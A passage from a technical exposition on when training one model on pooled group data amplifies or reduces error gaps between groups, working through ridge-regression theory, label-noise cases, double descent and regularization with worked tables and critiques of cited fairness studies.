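Subramonian and colleagues plot a phase diagram of the amplification ratio over a wide range of φ, with a very small penalty of λ = 0.000001. They report a local minimum near φ = 0.25. At the diagram's settings, however, the formulas give a pooled gap of zero near φ = 0.15, because the groups change places there.

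When the groups are of equal size and φ is 0.5, each separate model has as many features as training examples. It can then just barely fit its training data exactly, which makes its weights extremely sensitive to noise. With the diagram's penalty and the variances in the table, the separate models' errors reach about 700 in group 1 and 500 in group 2. The pooled gap is only about 0.95, so the ratio is less than 0.01. The pooled model has as many features as examples when φ is 1. Its errors then grow into the hundreds and are much larger for group 1, while the separate models' errors have fallen again. Subramonian and colleagues therefore list a φ close to 1 among the conditions in which practitioners should expect amplification.

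When there are more features than examples, covariance differences can cause a gap even if the labels have no noise and the groups share their true weights. A model can learn the weights only in the directions that its training examples cover. For uncorrelated, equally variable features and a negligible penalty, the pooled model misses a fraction 1 − 1/φ of the true weights' squared length. If φ is 2, the squared length is 1 and the variances are again 2 and 1, the pooled errors are 1 and 0.5. Separate models each have half as many examples and miss three quarters of the squared length instead of half, so their errors are 1.5 and 0.75. Here pooling reduces both groups' errors and narrows the gap from 0.75 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.67.

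So the same difference in spread has opposite effects depending on why the weights are wrong. If the cause is label noise and each group has more examples than features, separate models have equal errors and pooling creates a gap. If there are too few examples to cover all the features, the separate models already have a gap and pooling reduces it.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, analyze the noise-free case with shared weights in more detail. They let one group's covariance be a small multiple ε of the other's, and find that its error is about ε times the other group's. They suggest that this difference in scale could arise when two hospitals record the same features in different units. That example does not quite fit their assumption of shared weights, because changing a feature's units also changes its correct weight.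 A better example is two groups whose features really do vary by different amounts.

### What the amplification ratio leaves out

Subramonian and colleagues follow Bell and Sagun in comparing the jointly trained model with separate models for each group, because this isolates the disparity that joint training adds. A ratio also has no units, so datasets whose outcomes have different scales can be compared. Both are good reasons, but the worked examples show that the ratio can be misleading.

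One problem with the ratio is its small denominator. In the table above, the separate-model gap is zero in every row, so the ratio is undefined. The phase diagram avoids this only because it uses a tiny penalty, which shrinks the two groups' weights by slightly different amounts. At φ = 0.1, the penalty produces a separate-model gap of about 0.0000004. Dividing the pooled gap of 0.08 by this number gives a ratio of more than 200,000. A penalty ten times smaller would make the ratio about ten times larger without noticeably changing anyone's predictions. As φ increases, the ratio falls to zero near φ = 0.15, where pooling is worse for both groups than separate training. In this part of the diagram, the position of the minimum is informative, but the height of the curve mainly reflects the choice of penalty.

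The same problem would affect an estimate from real data. If two groups are about equally difficult, random error in the measured separate-model gap can be as large as the gap itself. An analyst who reports only the ratio might find large amplification in one sample and little in the next. The difference between the pooled gap and the separate-model gap is more stable and has the same units as the models' errors.

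A ratio above 1 also does not mean that pooling harmed anyone. In the example where both groups have the same true weights, pooling reduced the error from 0.25 in both groups to 0.150 in group 1 and 0.075 in group 2. The ratio is infinite because the gap was zero before pooling. People in group 1 might reasonably object that group 2 gained more, but going back to separate models would raise group 1's error by two thirds.

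In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), one model dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. In the example with the same true weights, neither pooled nor separate training dominates, because pooling gives both groups smaller errors but a larger gap. In the table, where the true weights differ, separate models dominate at φ = 0.1, while pooling dominates at φ = 2 without noise. The ratio does not distinguish the first two of these three cases.

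Fallah and colleagues assume that separate models are not an option. They note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that people commonly interpret it as forbidding different predictive models for different groups. Such a lender can compare only shared models with each other. If the groups have different true weights, moving the shared weights toward one group's correct values moves them away from the other's. In the example with unlimited data, equalizing the errors at 0.34δ² would raise group 1's error by about 0.12δ² and lower group 2's by about 0.10δ².

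Fallah and colleagues prove that estimating a shared model from limited data can also raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the weighted average of the two hardly changes. In the table's example, the part of the error caused by different true weights rises from 0.22 to 0.29 in group 1 between unlimited data and φ = 0.1, but only from 0.444 to 0.448 in group 2. Fallah and colleagues find a similar combination of random error and error from the difference in true weights in logistic regression. This suggests that the mechanism is not limited to squared error, though the result does not give the rate of wrong decisions.

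If the true weights are the same for both groups, a lender has no such conflict. With variances of 2 and 1, the gap between the groups equals the squared error in the shared weights, and group 1's error is twice that. Any change that brings the weights closer to the truth therefore reduces both errors and the gap. Doubling the sample to 1,000 people per group lowers group 1's error from 0.150 to 0.071, and lowers both group 2's error and the gap from 0.075 to 0.035.

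## Groups whose labels contain different amounts of error

In the ridge regression examples, both groups had equally noisy labels. One group's labels could be noisier if, for example, a school had less consistent examiners mark that group's finals. The extra noise widens the gap between models trained separately on each group, but pooling the groups' data can remove that gap completely.

Suppose each group has 200 pupils and 100 features. The features vary in the same way in both groups, the true weights are the same, and there is no penalty. Label noise has a variance of 1 in group 1 and 4 in group 2. Each separate model has half as many features as examples, so its error is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 times its group's noise variance, which is 1 for group 1 and 4 for group 2.

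For the pooled model, let X hold the features of all 400 pupils and ε their label noise. The fitted weights differ from the true weights by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. Each pupil adds to the expected squared error in proportion to their label's noise variance. Both groups have the same distribution of features, so their average contributions differ only because of noise variance. The total is therefore the same as if every label had the average noise variance of 2.5. The feature-to-sample ratio is now 0.25, so the pooled error is 2.5 × 0.25/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.83. Both groups have this error because they share the fitted weights, the true weights and the feature covariance.

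Pooling therefore shrinks the gap from 3 to 0, and both groups benefit. However, group 1 benefits only if the noise ratio c (group 2's noise variance divided by group 1's) is below (3 − 2φ)/(1 − 2φ), which is 5 in this example. At c = 9, the pooled error is 1.67 for both groups, so the gap is still zero, but group 1's error would be lower with a separate model.

When the noise in the test labels is included, the errors are 2 and 8 for the separate models and 1.83 and 4.83 for the pooled model, so the amplification ratio is 0.5 instead of 0.

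### Unequal noise and unequal feature spread

When the groups differ in feature spread, the result depends on which group has the noisier labels. In the earlier example, the feature variances are 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, φ = 0.1, and the groups share the same true weights. If the noise variance is 1 in group 1 and c in group 2, the formulas give pooled errors of 0.095 + 0.055c for group 1 and half as much for group 2. With separate models, the errors are 0.25 and 0.25c. Pooling amplifies the gap only when c is between about 0.73 and 1.34. At c = 4, pooling cuts the gap from 0.75 to 0.16, but group 1 now has the larger error, even though its labels are more accurate. Its error is 0.31, compared with 0.16 for group 2 and 0.25 for group 1 with its own model.

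Subramonian and colleagues derive a simple formula for a more extreme difference in spread. In their Corollary M.1, the variance along the k-th axis of the features is k^(−β₁) in group 1 and k^(−β₂) in group 2, with β₁ larger than β₂, so the variance declines more slowly from one axis to the next in group 2. The corollary assumes equally large groups and no penalty. It covers models with random projections if they have at least as many parameters as features and there are no more features than examples in each group. Without a penalty, such a model gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares.

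The proof rests on one approximation. Along the k-th axis, group 2's variance is k^(β₁−β₂) times group 1's. As the number of features grows, this ratio becomes enormous on nearly all axes, and the proof treats it as infinite on every one. Group 2's examples then determine the pooled weights almost alone. Any remaining errors in the weights hardly affect group 1, whose features vary so little by comparison. In the limit, the discounts e₁ and e₂ are 1 and 1 − 2φ, and the errors are

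pooled model: 0 for group 1 and 2φσ₂²/(1 − 2φ) for group 2

separate models: 2φσ₁²/(1 − 2φ) for group 1 and 2φσ₂²/(1 − 2φ) for group 2.

Differences in true weights have a negligible effect because their contribution is averaged over all the axes, and the variance along most axes shrinks toward zero. Subramonian and colleagues note that this step fails if the weights differ enough on the low-variance axes.

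Dividing the pooled gap by the separate-model gap gives

amplification ratio = c/|c − 1|.

When c is above 1, the ratio is c/(c − 1), which exceeds 1. When c is below 1, the ratio is c/(1 − c), which exceeds 1 only if c is above 1/2. Pooling therefore amplifies the gap whenever the group with the slower-declining spectrum has more than half the other group's noise variance. The table gives the errors for φ = 0.2 and a noise variance of 1 in group 1.

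| c | Separate, group 1 | Separate, group 2 | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Separate gap | Pooled gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

As in the earlier examples, the infinite ratio at c = 1 comes only from a zero denominator.

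For c below 1, group 1 has the larger error with separate models and group 2 has the larger error with the pooled one. The ratio doesn't show this reversal. At c = 0.5 it is 1, as it would be if pooling had changed nothing. The signed gap, group 2's error minus group 1's, does show it, going from −0.33 to 0.33. At c = 4, the signed gap goes from 2.00 to 2.67. Pooling raises it by 0.67 in every row because it lowers group 1's error by that amount. Group 2's error doesn't change, so pooling harms neither group.

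Subramonian and colleagues tested the corollary on simulated data with 400 examples, 80 features and 25 runs, and found that it generally predicts how the ratio varies with c. The theoretical curves they plot come from the full theorem, so a close fit to those curves is weaker evidence for the corollary, which can be inaccurate with only 80 features. If the exponents differ by 1 and the groups share their true weights, the full formulas give pooled errors of 0.03 and 0.59 at c = 1, close to the limits of 0 and 0.67. But amplification occurs only for c between about 0.52 and 4.7. The corollary predicts a ratio of 1.33 at c = 4 and 1 for very large c, while the full formulas give 1.05 and 0.77. In a dataset of this size, the lower threshold of one half is still fairly accurate, but very noisy labels in group 2 can reduce the gap, contrary to the corollary.

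### Red and green digits

Subramonian and colleagues also tested unequal label noise in a classification task. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a random half of the images are red and the rest green, so color has no connection with the true label. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, after flipping the labels of 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones.

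Over 10 random seeds, the gap between separately trained networks became much larger than the pooled network's gap as training went on, so pooling reduced the disparity. In a second experiment, the red flip rate stayed at 5% while the green one varied. The separate-model gap generally grew with the noise ratio, while the pooled gap stayed fairly low.

Both results match the regression example with identical features. Random coloring makes the two groups' images alike except for color, and each digit belongs to the same class in both groups. Subramonian and colleagues therefore expect no gap when one model is trained on both groups, and a gap proportional to the difference in noise when each group has its own model. They use the flip probabilities, 0.05 and 0.25, in place of the noise variances.

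That substitution gives the right direction but the wrong size. Unlike additive noise, flipping labels also weakens the signal. With labels coded +1 and −1, the average recorded label of a digit whose true label is +1 is 0.9 if it is red and 0.5 if it is green. In a regression, the green group's weights would therefore be only 5/9 as large as the red group's, which contradicts the assumption that their true weights are equal. The variances of the recorded labels are 0.19 for red and 0.75 for green. Dividing each variance by the square of the corresponding average gives 0.23 and 3, so green labels are about 13 times as noisy as red ones, not 5 times.

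These differences matter less for decisions, since shrinking a score doesn't change its sign. The theory also leaves out the network's nonlinearity and its ability to use color. Training was also short, at 80 steps of 250 images. With unlimited data and training, a network trained only on green digits should learn the same rule as one trained on red digits, since a 25% chance of a flip still leaves most labels correct, and the separate-model gap would disappear. The experiment is good evidence that pooling helps when random errors slow learning for one group, but it doesn't support any particular value of the ratio.

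### Errors that run in one direction

Many real label errors occur mostly in one direction. A health record may omit a disease that a patient has but rarely list one that the patient lacks. Arrest records omit crimes that the police never discovered. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct such errors, uses the term group-dependent noise for errors whose probability depends on both the true label and the group.

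Let η be the true probability that a person with certain features is positive. If a fraction ρ of all labels flip at random, the recorded probability is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η. As long as ρ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when η is, so the most accurate decision stays the same. If instead a fraction γ of true positives appear as negatives, the recorded probability is (1 − γ)η, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, write for offenses that never lead to an arrest. This is above one half only when

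η > 1/(2(1 − γ)).

If 20% of true positives are recorded as negatives, a classifier trained on the recorded labels predicts a positive only when the true probability exceeds 62.5%. If 40% are, the threshold rises to 83%, and if 50% or more are, the classifier never predicts a positive.

When a fraction γ of positives are mislabeled as negative, a linear classifier's boundary shifts parallel to itself. If the score is the log-odds of being positive, the cutoff moves from 0 to −log(1 − 2γ), while the relative weights of the features stay the same. In least squares with labels coded 0 and 1 and plentiful data, for example, the missed positives multiply every weight and the constant by 1 − γ. Every prediction shrinks by the same factor while the cutoff stays at one half, so the boundary moves without changing direction.

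In a hypothetical clinic, two groups of patients are the same size, and half of each group has a disease. The features have the same distribution in both groups. They are normally distributed within each class, with a separation D of 2 between the classes. Group 1's records are accurate. The table gives the share of true cases that a classifier would detect if it had plentiful data and matched the recorded labels as often as possible.

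| Labels in group 2 | Separate model, group 1 | Separate model, group 2 | Pooled model, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 40% of all labels flipped at random | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 40% of true cases recorded as healthy | 84% | 58% | 77% |

Random label flips make no difference here because there is plenty of data. Missed cases cause a 26-point gap between separate models, and collecting more of the same records would not reduce it. Training one model on both groups closes the gap because the model cannot distinguish the groups, so it behaves as if 20% of all cases had been missed. Group 2 gains 19 points, while group 1, whose records were accurate, loses 7.

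### Features that reveal the group

The protection from pooling disappears if the features show who belongs to which group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this with the identity

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where y is the recorded label and a the group. If the features x say nothing about the group, p(a | x) is just each group's share of the population, and everyone gets the same blend of the two groups' labeling rules. If x identifies the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each. A linear classifier needs only one feature that tracks membership, because that feature's weight acts as a different constant for each group. In the clinic's case, such a feature would bring back the whole 26-point gap.

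Jones and Glocker tested this with image classifiers on 11 combinations of a medical dataset and a patient characteristic. In each, they relabeled a random 25% of one group's positive training images as negative, then compared the models' accuracy on clean test labels with that of models trained on clean data. They also measured how well a patient's group could be predicted from the images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When this score was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabeled group's accuracy fell further as the score rose.

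Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern with logistic regression. They changed positive training labels to negative only for the disadvantaged group and left the test labels unchanged. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates, averaged over 10 runs.

| Dataset and groups | How well features identify the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped |
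|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime, by race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the last three datasets, the other group's true-positive rate fell too, which kept the gap from growing as much. The datasets also differ in group sizes and base rates, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of features that identify the group. Ceccon and colleagues got better evidence from the income and employment data by removing the features most correlated with the group one at a time. With fewer of these features left, flipping more labels widened the gap less.

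Another experiment left the disadvantaged group out of training. In six of eight comparisons, two of which used image networks, this gave a smaller gap than including the group with 20% of its positive labels flipped. Most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Even so, adding records from a group does little good if their labels are wrong in the same direction.

### Testing on the same faulty labels

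If the test labels omit the same cases as the training labels, the shifted boundary looks correct. In the clinic's group 2, the classifier trained on the faulty record misclassifies 23% of patients, while the one trained on accurate labels misclassifies 16%. Measured against the faulty record, their error rates are 26% and 30%, so the clinic would choose the worse classifier. That classifier predicts disease for 31% of group 2 and the record lists 30%, so comparing predictions with labels would also seem to show almost no bias amplification, although the true rate is 50%.

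Requiring equal true-positive rates on faulty labels can also hurt one group without helping the other. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives a small example in which group A's labels are accurate and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier constrained to have equal true-positive rates on the recorded labels has a rate of 50% in both groups, but on the true labels its rates are 50% in A and 67% in B. Without the constraint, a classifier trained on both groups together would find every positive in A and the same 67% in B.

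Random flips instead make a gap appear where none exists. With 40% of group 2's test labels flipped, the clinic's classifier appears to find 57% of that group's cases, although it actually finds 84% in both groups. Wang and colleagues prove that if two groups are identical except for random flips in one of them, only an uninformative classifier, which flags actual positives and actual negatives equally often, has equal measured true-positive rates in both groups. In a census dataset on income, they flipped 30% of women's labels at random, left men's labels accurate, and then imposed equal true-positive rates. Men's accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, and their false-positive rate rose from 47% to 84%.

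Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the hidden gap. If the groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate on the recorded labels, their true-positive rates on accurate labels differ by the product of two differences: the recorded true-positive rate minus the recorded false-positive rate, and one group's miss rate minus the other's. The proof assumes that predictions depend on the true label only through the recorded one. This conflicts with their noise model, in which errors don't depend on a person's features. Under that model, missed cases have the same mix of features as recorded ones, so a classifier flags both equally often.

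Their warning still holds, but when the only errors are missed cases the hidden gap is in false positives. Recorded cases are then a random sample of true cases, so the measured true-positive rate is right. If m is the share of recorded negatives who are really positive, then

measured false-positive rate = (1 − m) × true false-positive rate + m × true-positive rate.

In the clinic's group 2, m is 2/7. Suppose a classifier has a measured true-positive rate of 80% and a measured false-positive rate of 30% in both groups. Its actual false-positive rate in group 2 is 10%, so the groups' actual rates differ by 20 points even though their measured rates are equal.

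Omissions may also depend on people's features, and then the recorded data can't determine the true error rates. Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far the true rates could be from the recorded ones for COMPAS, the reoffending score. About 39% of white defendants had a recorded rearrest, and their measured false-negative rate was 48%. If another 12% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, their reoffending rate would equal the one recorded for Black defendants. Their true false-negative rate could then be anywhere from about 37% to 60%, depending on how the hidden reoffenders were divided between the high-risk and low-risk categories. For most such divisions, the racial disparities are larger than the measured ones. This calculation assumes that arrest records are accurate for Black defendants and that nobody is arrested without having offended.

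Medical imaging has the same problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes a "biased ruler" effect, in which semi-automatic labels distort the measured differences in a model's performance between groups. It also found that training on such labels amplified bias even when age groups were balanced. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, compared cutoffs set on clean and on faulty validation labels. When the errors affected one easily identified subgroup, its true-positive rate fell only slightly with the cutoff set on clean labels but dropped to 0.518 with the one set on faulty labels, as would be expected if the boundary had shifted in parallel. For two smaller subgroups, setting the cutoff on clean labels did not prevent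 the loss, probably because a cutoff shared by everyone can't undo a shift that affects only a few.

### Diagnoses missing from health records

In these studies, the researchers mostly added the errors themselves. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, instead measured errors in the records of 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a study that tested everyone's blood at enrollment. The records lacked a diagnosis for 19% of participants with blood values in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anemia. A single blood test is not a diagnosis, so some of these omissions may reflect a doctor's judgment about a borderline value.

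Jeong and colleagues trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood tests, then used each to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis to test. Logistic regression found 22% fewer people with diabetes-range values and 21% fewer with anemia-range values when trained on diagnoses instead of blood tests. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, gave similar results. With boosting, the decrease in diabetes cases found was entirely among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood tests, while the figure for white participants did not change. Much of the improvement came from selecting 74% of non-white participants for testing instead of 26%, and only about 3% of the non-white participants selected by either model had diabetes-range values.

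The group expected to have more missed diagnoses doesn't always have them. Among participants with anemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of anemia, compared with 36% of white participants. Later diagnoses aren't a reliable test either. Of the boosting models for anemia, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying people whose blood values were already in the anemia range.

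If the error rates are known, changing the training loss can correct for them. For a miss rate of γ, the method that Wang and colleagues adapt gives each recorded positive a weight of 1/(1 − γ) as a positive and −γ/(1 − γ) as a negative, and leaves recorded negatives unchanged. These weights, which are 1.67 and −0.67 at a miss rate of 40%, make the average loss equal the loss on accurate labels. But a low rate of recorded disease could mean that a group is healthy or that its cases go unrecorded, and researchers can't tell which from the records alone. They can if they have accurate labels for some of the people. Jeong and colleagues used blood tests for a random 10% of the training participants. For diabetes and kidney disease, training directly on those tests worked as well as correcting the recorded labels, and for anemia it worked better.

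## Model size, regularization and features that only the minority has

The ridge regressions so far had one fitted weight per feature, so a model could gain weights only if the data gained features. But developers can widen a neural network without collecting new measurements. Subramonian and colleagues therefore base their main theorem, Theorem 3.1, on a linear model whose size can vary independently of its data.

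### Size as a number of random combinations

The model computes m new features, each a randomly weighted sum of all d original features, and fits a ridge regression to them. The random weights stay fixed, so the model has m adjustable parameters. It is equivalent to a linear neural network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output layer.

The predictions are still linear in the original features. If S is the matrix of random weights and η the vector of fitted parameters, the prediction is w·x with w = Sη. The model can represent every weight vector w if m is at least d, but only some of them if m is smaller.

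The parameter-to-sample ratio ψ is m/n. If there are at least as many features as examples, a model with ψ = 1 has just enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, which is called the interpolation threshold. A separate model for one of two equally large groups has only n/2 examples to fit, so it reaches its threshold at ψ = 0.5.

Test error peaks at the threshold. Below it, the model has fewer parameters than examples, so some of the label noise averages out. At the threshold, only one set of parameters reproduces every label, including the noise. Some combinations of features barely vary in the sample, and fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. Above the threshold, many sets of parameters fit the labels, and a tiny penalty selects the one with the smallest weights, so error falls again. Researchers call this rise and second fall double descent.

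A corollary of the theorem gives the size of the peak for a separate model. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance a, the true weights have squared length r², and there is no penalty. If the model has fewer parameters than features and fewer than the group's nₛ examples, then

error = [σₛ²ψₛ + a r²(1 − m/d)] / (1 − ψₛ), where ψₛ = m/nₛ.

The term a r²(1 − m/d) is the part of the signal that m random combinations miss. The model cannot represent this part, so it acts like extra label noise. As ψₛ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the effect of both kinds of noise grows without limit.

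Theorem 3.1 gives the corresponding errors for a pooled model. Two of its six unknowns are the discounts e₁ and e₂ from ordinary ridge regression, two measure sensitivity to each group's noise, and two describe the random mixing. If the model can fit every label and the penalty is negligible, both discounts fall to zero, because the training error is then zero regardless of the error on new examples.

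### Where pooling amplifies the gap

The table shows how the amplification ratio changes with model size when there are twice as many features as examples. It uses the settings of Subramonian and colleagues' phase diagram: two groups of equal size, feature variances of 2 and 1, a noise variance of 1, and true weights with squared lengths of 2 and 3. The regularization penalty is negligible.

| ψ | Separate, group 1 | Separate, group 2 | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Ratio |
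|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 42.5 | 21.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Very large | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Very small models predict nearly zero for everyone, whether pooled or separate, so the ratio starts at 1. It drops toward zero at ψ = 0.5, where the separate models reach their threshold and their gap becomes very large. The ratio peaks at ψ = 1, where the pooled model reaches its own threshold and its gap becomes very large. For larger models, the ratio declines but levels off above 1, a plateau that Subramonian and colleagues found whenever there were more features than examples.

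At ψ = 0.4, the ratio is low only because the separate models are so poor. The pooled model has a larger error for each group than a model that predicts zero for everyone. Even the largest pooled model does worse for group 1 than predicting zero.

When there are fewer features than examples, the pooled model never fits every label, however many parameters it has. Once the number of parameters m reaches the number of features d, a model without a penalty is equivalent to ordinary least squares, so adding more parameters has no effect and the pooled gap levels off.

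The most persistent amplification occurs when the numbers of features and examples are about equal. At φ = 0.9, the pooled errors level off at about 18 for group 1 and 9 for group 2, a gap about 21 times the 0.44 gap between very large separate models. This amplification is due more to the number of features than to the number of parameters, although Subramonian and colleagues describe it as overparameterization amplifying bias. Least squares on 360 features and 400 examples is very sensitive to noise, and adding random combinations of the same 360 features doesn't reduce that sensitivity.

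Simulations with 400 training examples and 25 runs per setting tested the theorem. In the main experiment, the feature variances were 0.5 and 1, and only group 1 had appreciable label noise. The measured gaps and ratios followed the predicted curves closely, although the largest values varied a lot between runs. The theory therefore works at modest sample sizes, at least for normally distributed data.

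Larger differences in spread can add further peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob prove that if one group's variance is a tiny fraction of the other's, error also peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples in the high-variance group. The low-variance group's examples add so little to the squared error that a model of this size fits almost entirely to the high-variance group. This peak can occur without label noise or a difference in true weights. Near the peak, the high-variance group's error grows as the difference in spread increases, while the low-variance group's error shrinks.

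They tested this on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial linear labels, after shrinking one group's pixel values so that its variance was a thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of the other's. With 500 images in total, one peak stayed at 500 parameters and the other moved with the size of the high-variance group. In simulated data with four groups of very different scales, peaks appeared at 50, 150, 350 and 600 parameters, which are the running totals of the group sizes.

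### Penalties and training time

All these peaks occur when the regularization penalty is negligible. In practice, analysts choose the penalty using held-out data, and a reasonable choice changes the results greatly.

The next table gives errors for ordinary ridge regression at φ = 0.75, the value in Subramonian and colleagues' regularization experiments, with the other settings as before. When m is very large, the random-combination model becomes ordinary ridge regression with a rescaled λ.

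| Penalty λ | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Pooled gap | Separate gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.61 | 1.72 |
| Near 0 | 6.30 | 3.24 | 3.07 | 0.33 | 9.2 |

Of these penalties, 0.5 gives both groups their smallest pooled errors, and the ratio there is below 1. Much of the amplification at low penalties therefore comes from overfitting that ordinary tuning would prevent. A penalty of 1 narrows the gap a little further but slightly increases both groups' errors. A very large penalty brings the ratio back to 1, but only because the model then predicts zero for everyone.

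Subramonian and colleagues report that as the penalty decreases, the ratio generally falls below 1 and levels off for small models (ψ below 1), but rises above 1 and levels off for large models (ψ above 1). Near ψ = 1, the ratio first falls and then rises, so an intermediate penalty gives the least amplification.

These trends depend on the settings more than the summary suggests. In the table, the ratio falls and then rises even though the model is very large. The dividing line also isn't always at ψ = 1. With the same variances and a negligible penalty, the ratio is 0.75 at ψ = 0.4, 1.2 at 0.6 and 3.4 at 0.8. With 400 examples, φ = 0.75 means 300 features, so the pooled model cannot fit all the labels at any size, and nothing special happens to it at ψ = 1. Subramonian and colleagues varied the feature variances in these experiments, and other values may move the dividing line.

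The paper extends the results to training time by setting λ = 1/t, where t is how long gradient descent has run. A short run leaves the weights close to their starting point of zero, much as a large penalty does. The correspondence comes from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which analyzes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along a direction in which the training features have variance s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares fit, and gradient descent keeps 1 − exp(−ts). When ts is 1, these fractions are 50% and 63%. When ts is 5, they are 83% and 99%.

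Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the weights under gradient descent stopped at time t is at most 1.69 times that under ridge regression with λ = 1/t. For predictions on new data, the bound holds on average over possible true weights. In their simulations, the two methods' errors were usually much closer than the bound requires.

But the bound applies to a single model's error and only loosely limits the gap in error between groups. If ridge regression gave errors of 1.0 and 0.9 for two groups, gradient descent could give 1.5 and 0.9 without breaking the bound, and the gap would be six times as large. The proof also assumes one set of true weights and equally noisy labels, while pooled groups may differ in both. Gradient descent can pass through phases that favor different groups, which no single penalty reproduces. The comparison supports the claim that early stopping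 resembles a penalty, but it isn't enough to determine the best time to stop.

### Conflicting evidence on larger models

Bell and Sagun found that wider ResNets amplified bias less, which seems to contradict the warning about overparameterization. Subramonian and colleagues themselves found that the pooled gap on Colored MNIST (the red and green digits) shrank and then leveled off as they widened a layer of the network, but the gap between separately trained networks did not shrink.

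In the theory, enlarging the model can either shrink or widen the gap. In the settings of the first table, the pooled gap is 1 for a tiny model at any φ. Enlarging the model reduces the gap to 0.08 if φ is 0.1 but raises it to 3.07 if φ is 0.75, and the effect reverses near φ = 0.5. Each Colored MNIST image has 2,352 pixel values and the training set has about 40,000 images, so φ is roughly 0.06 and the theory would predict a shrinking gap.

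This agreement is weak evidence. Labels in the size experiment were equally noisy for both colors, and color was random, so the theory predicts almost no gap between groups at any size, whether the networks are pooled or separate. The measured gaps probably came from chance, the network's use of color or the short training. It is also unclear what φ should be for the ResNets, because they learn their own features from the pixels. Subramonian and colleagues also note that random-feature models often cannot learn even a single unit of an ordinary nonlinear network, so some causes of amplification may differ in such networks.

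In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) show that nonlinearity can change how model size affects a minority. They assume that the majority and minority have identically distributed features but different true weights. In a model with random nonlinear features, increasing the size beyond the interpolation threshold always reduced the minority's error. In a plain linear model, which they had tried first, overparameterization made predictions for the minority worse when the signal was strong relative to the noise. They considered this a reason not to use linear models to explain deep networks, but it is the more relevant result for someone who uses a linear model with more features than examples.

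### Features that vary only in the minority

So far the groups have been equally large. Subramonian and colleagues also simulate a population in which 90% of people belong to group 1 and half of the features vary only in group 2, the minority. For example, a medical dataset might include measurements related to a rare condition that are constant for everyone without it. They call these features extraneous, although the features affect the minority's outcomes. Both groups have the same true weights.

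In one plotted setting, the shared features have a variance of 2 in both groups and the minority-only features have a variance of 0.2. With 400 people and 200 features, 360 people belong to the majority and 40 to the minority, and 100 features vary only in the minority. The label noise has a variance of 1, and the true weights have a squared length of 1, split equally between the two kinds of feature.

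The 100 minority-only features are always zero for the majority, so the model has to learn their weights from the 40 people in the minority. Without a penalty, a large model can use these features to fit the 40 minority labels exactly, whatever weights it gives the shared features. The shared weights are therefore the same as in a model trained on the majority alone.

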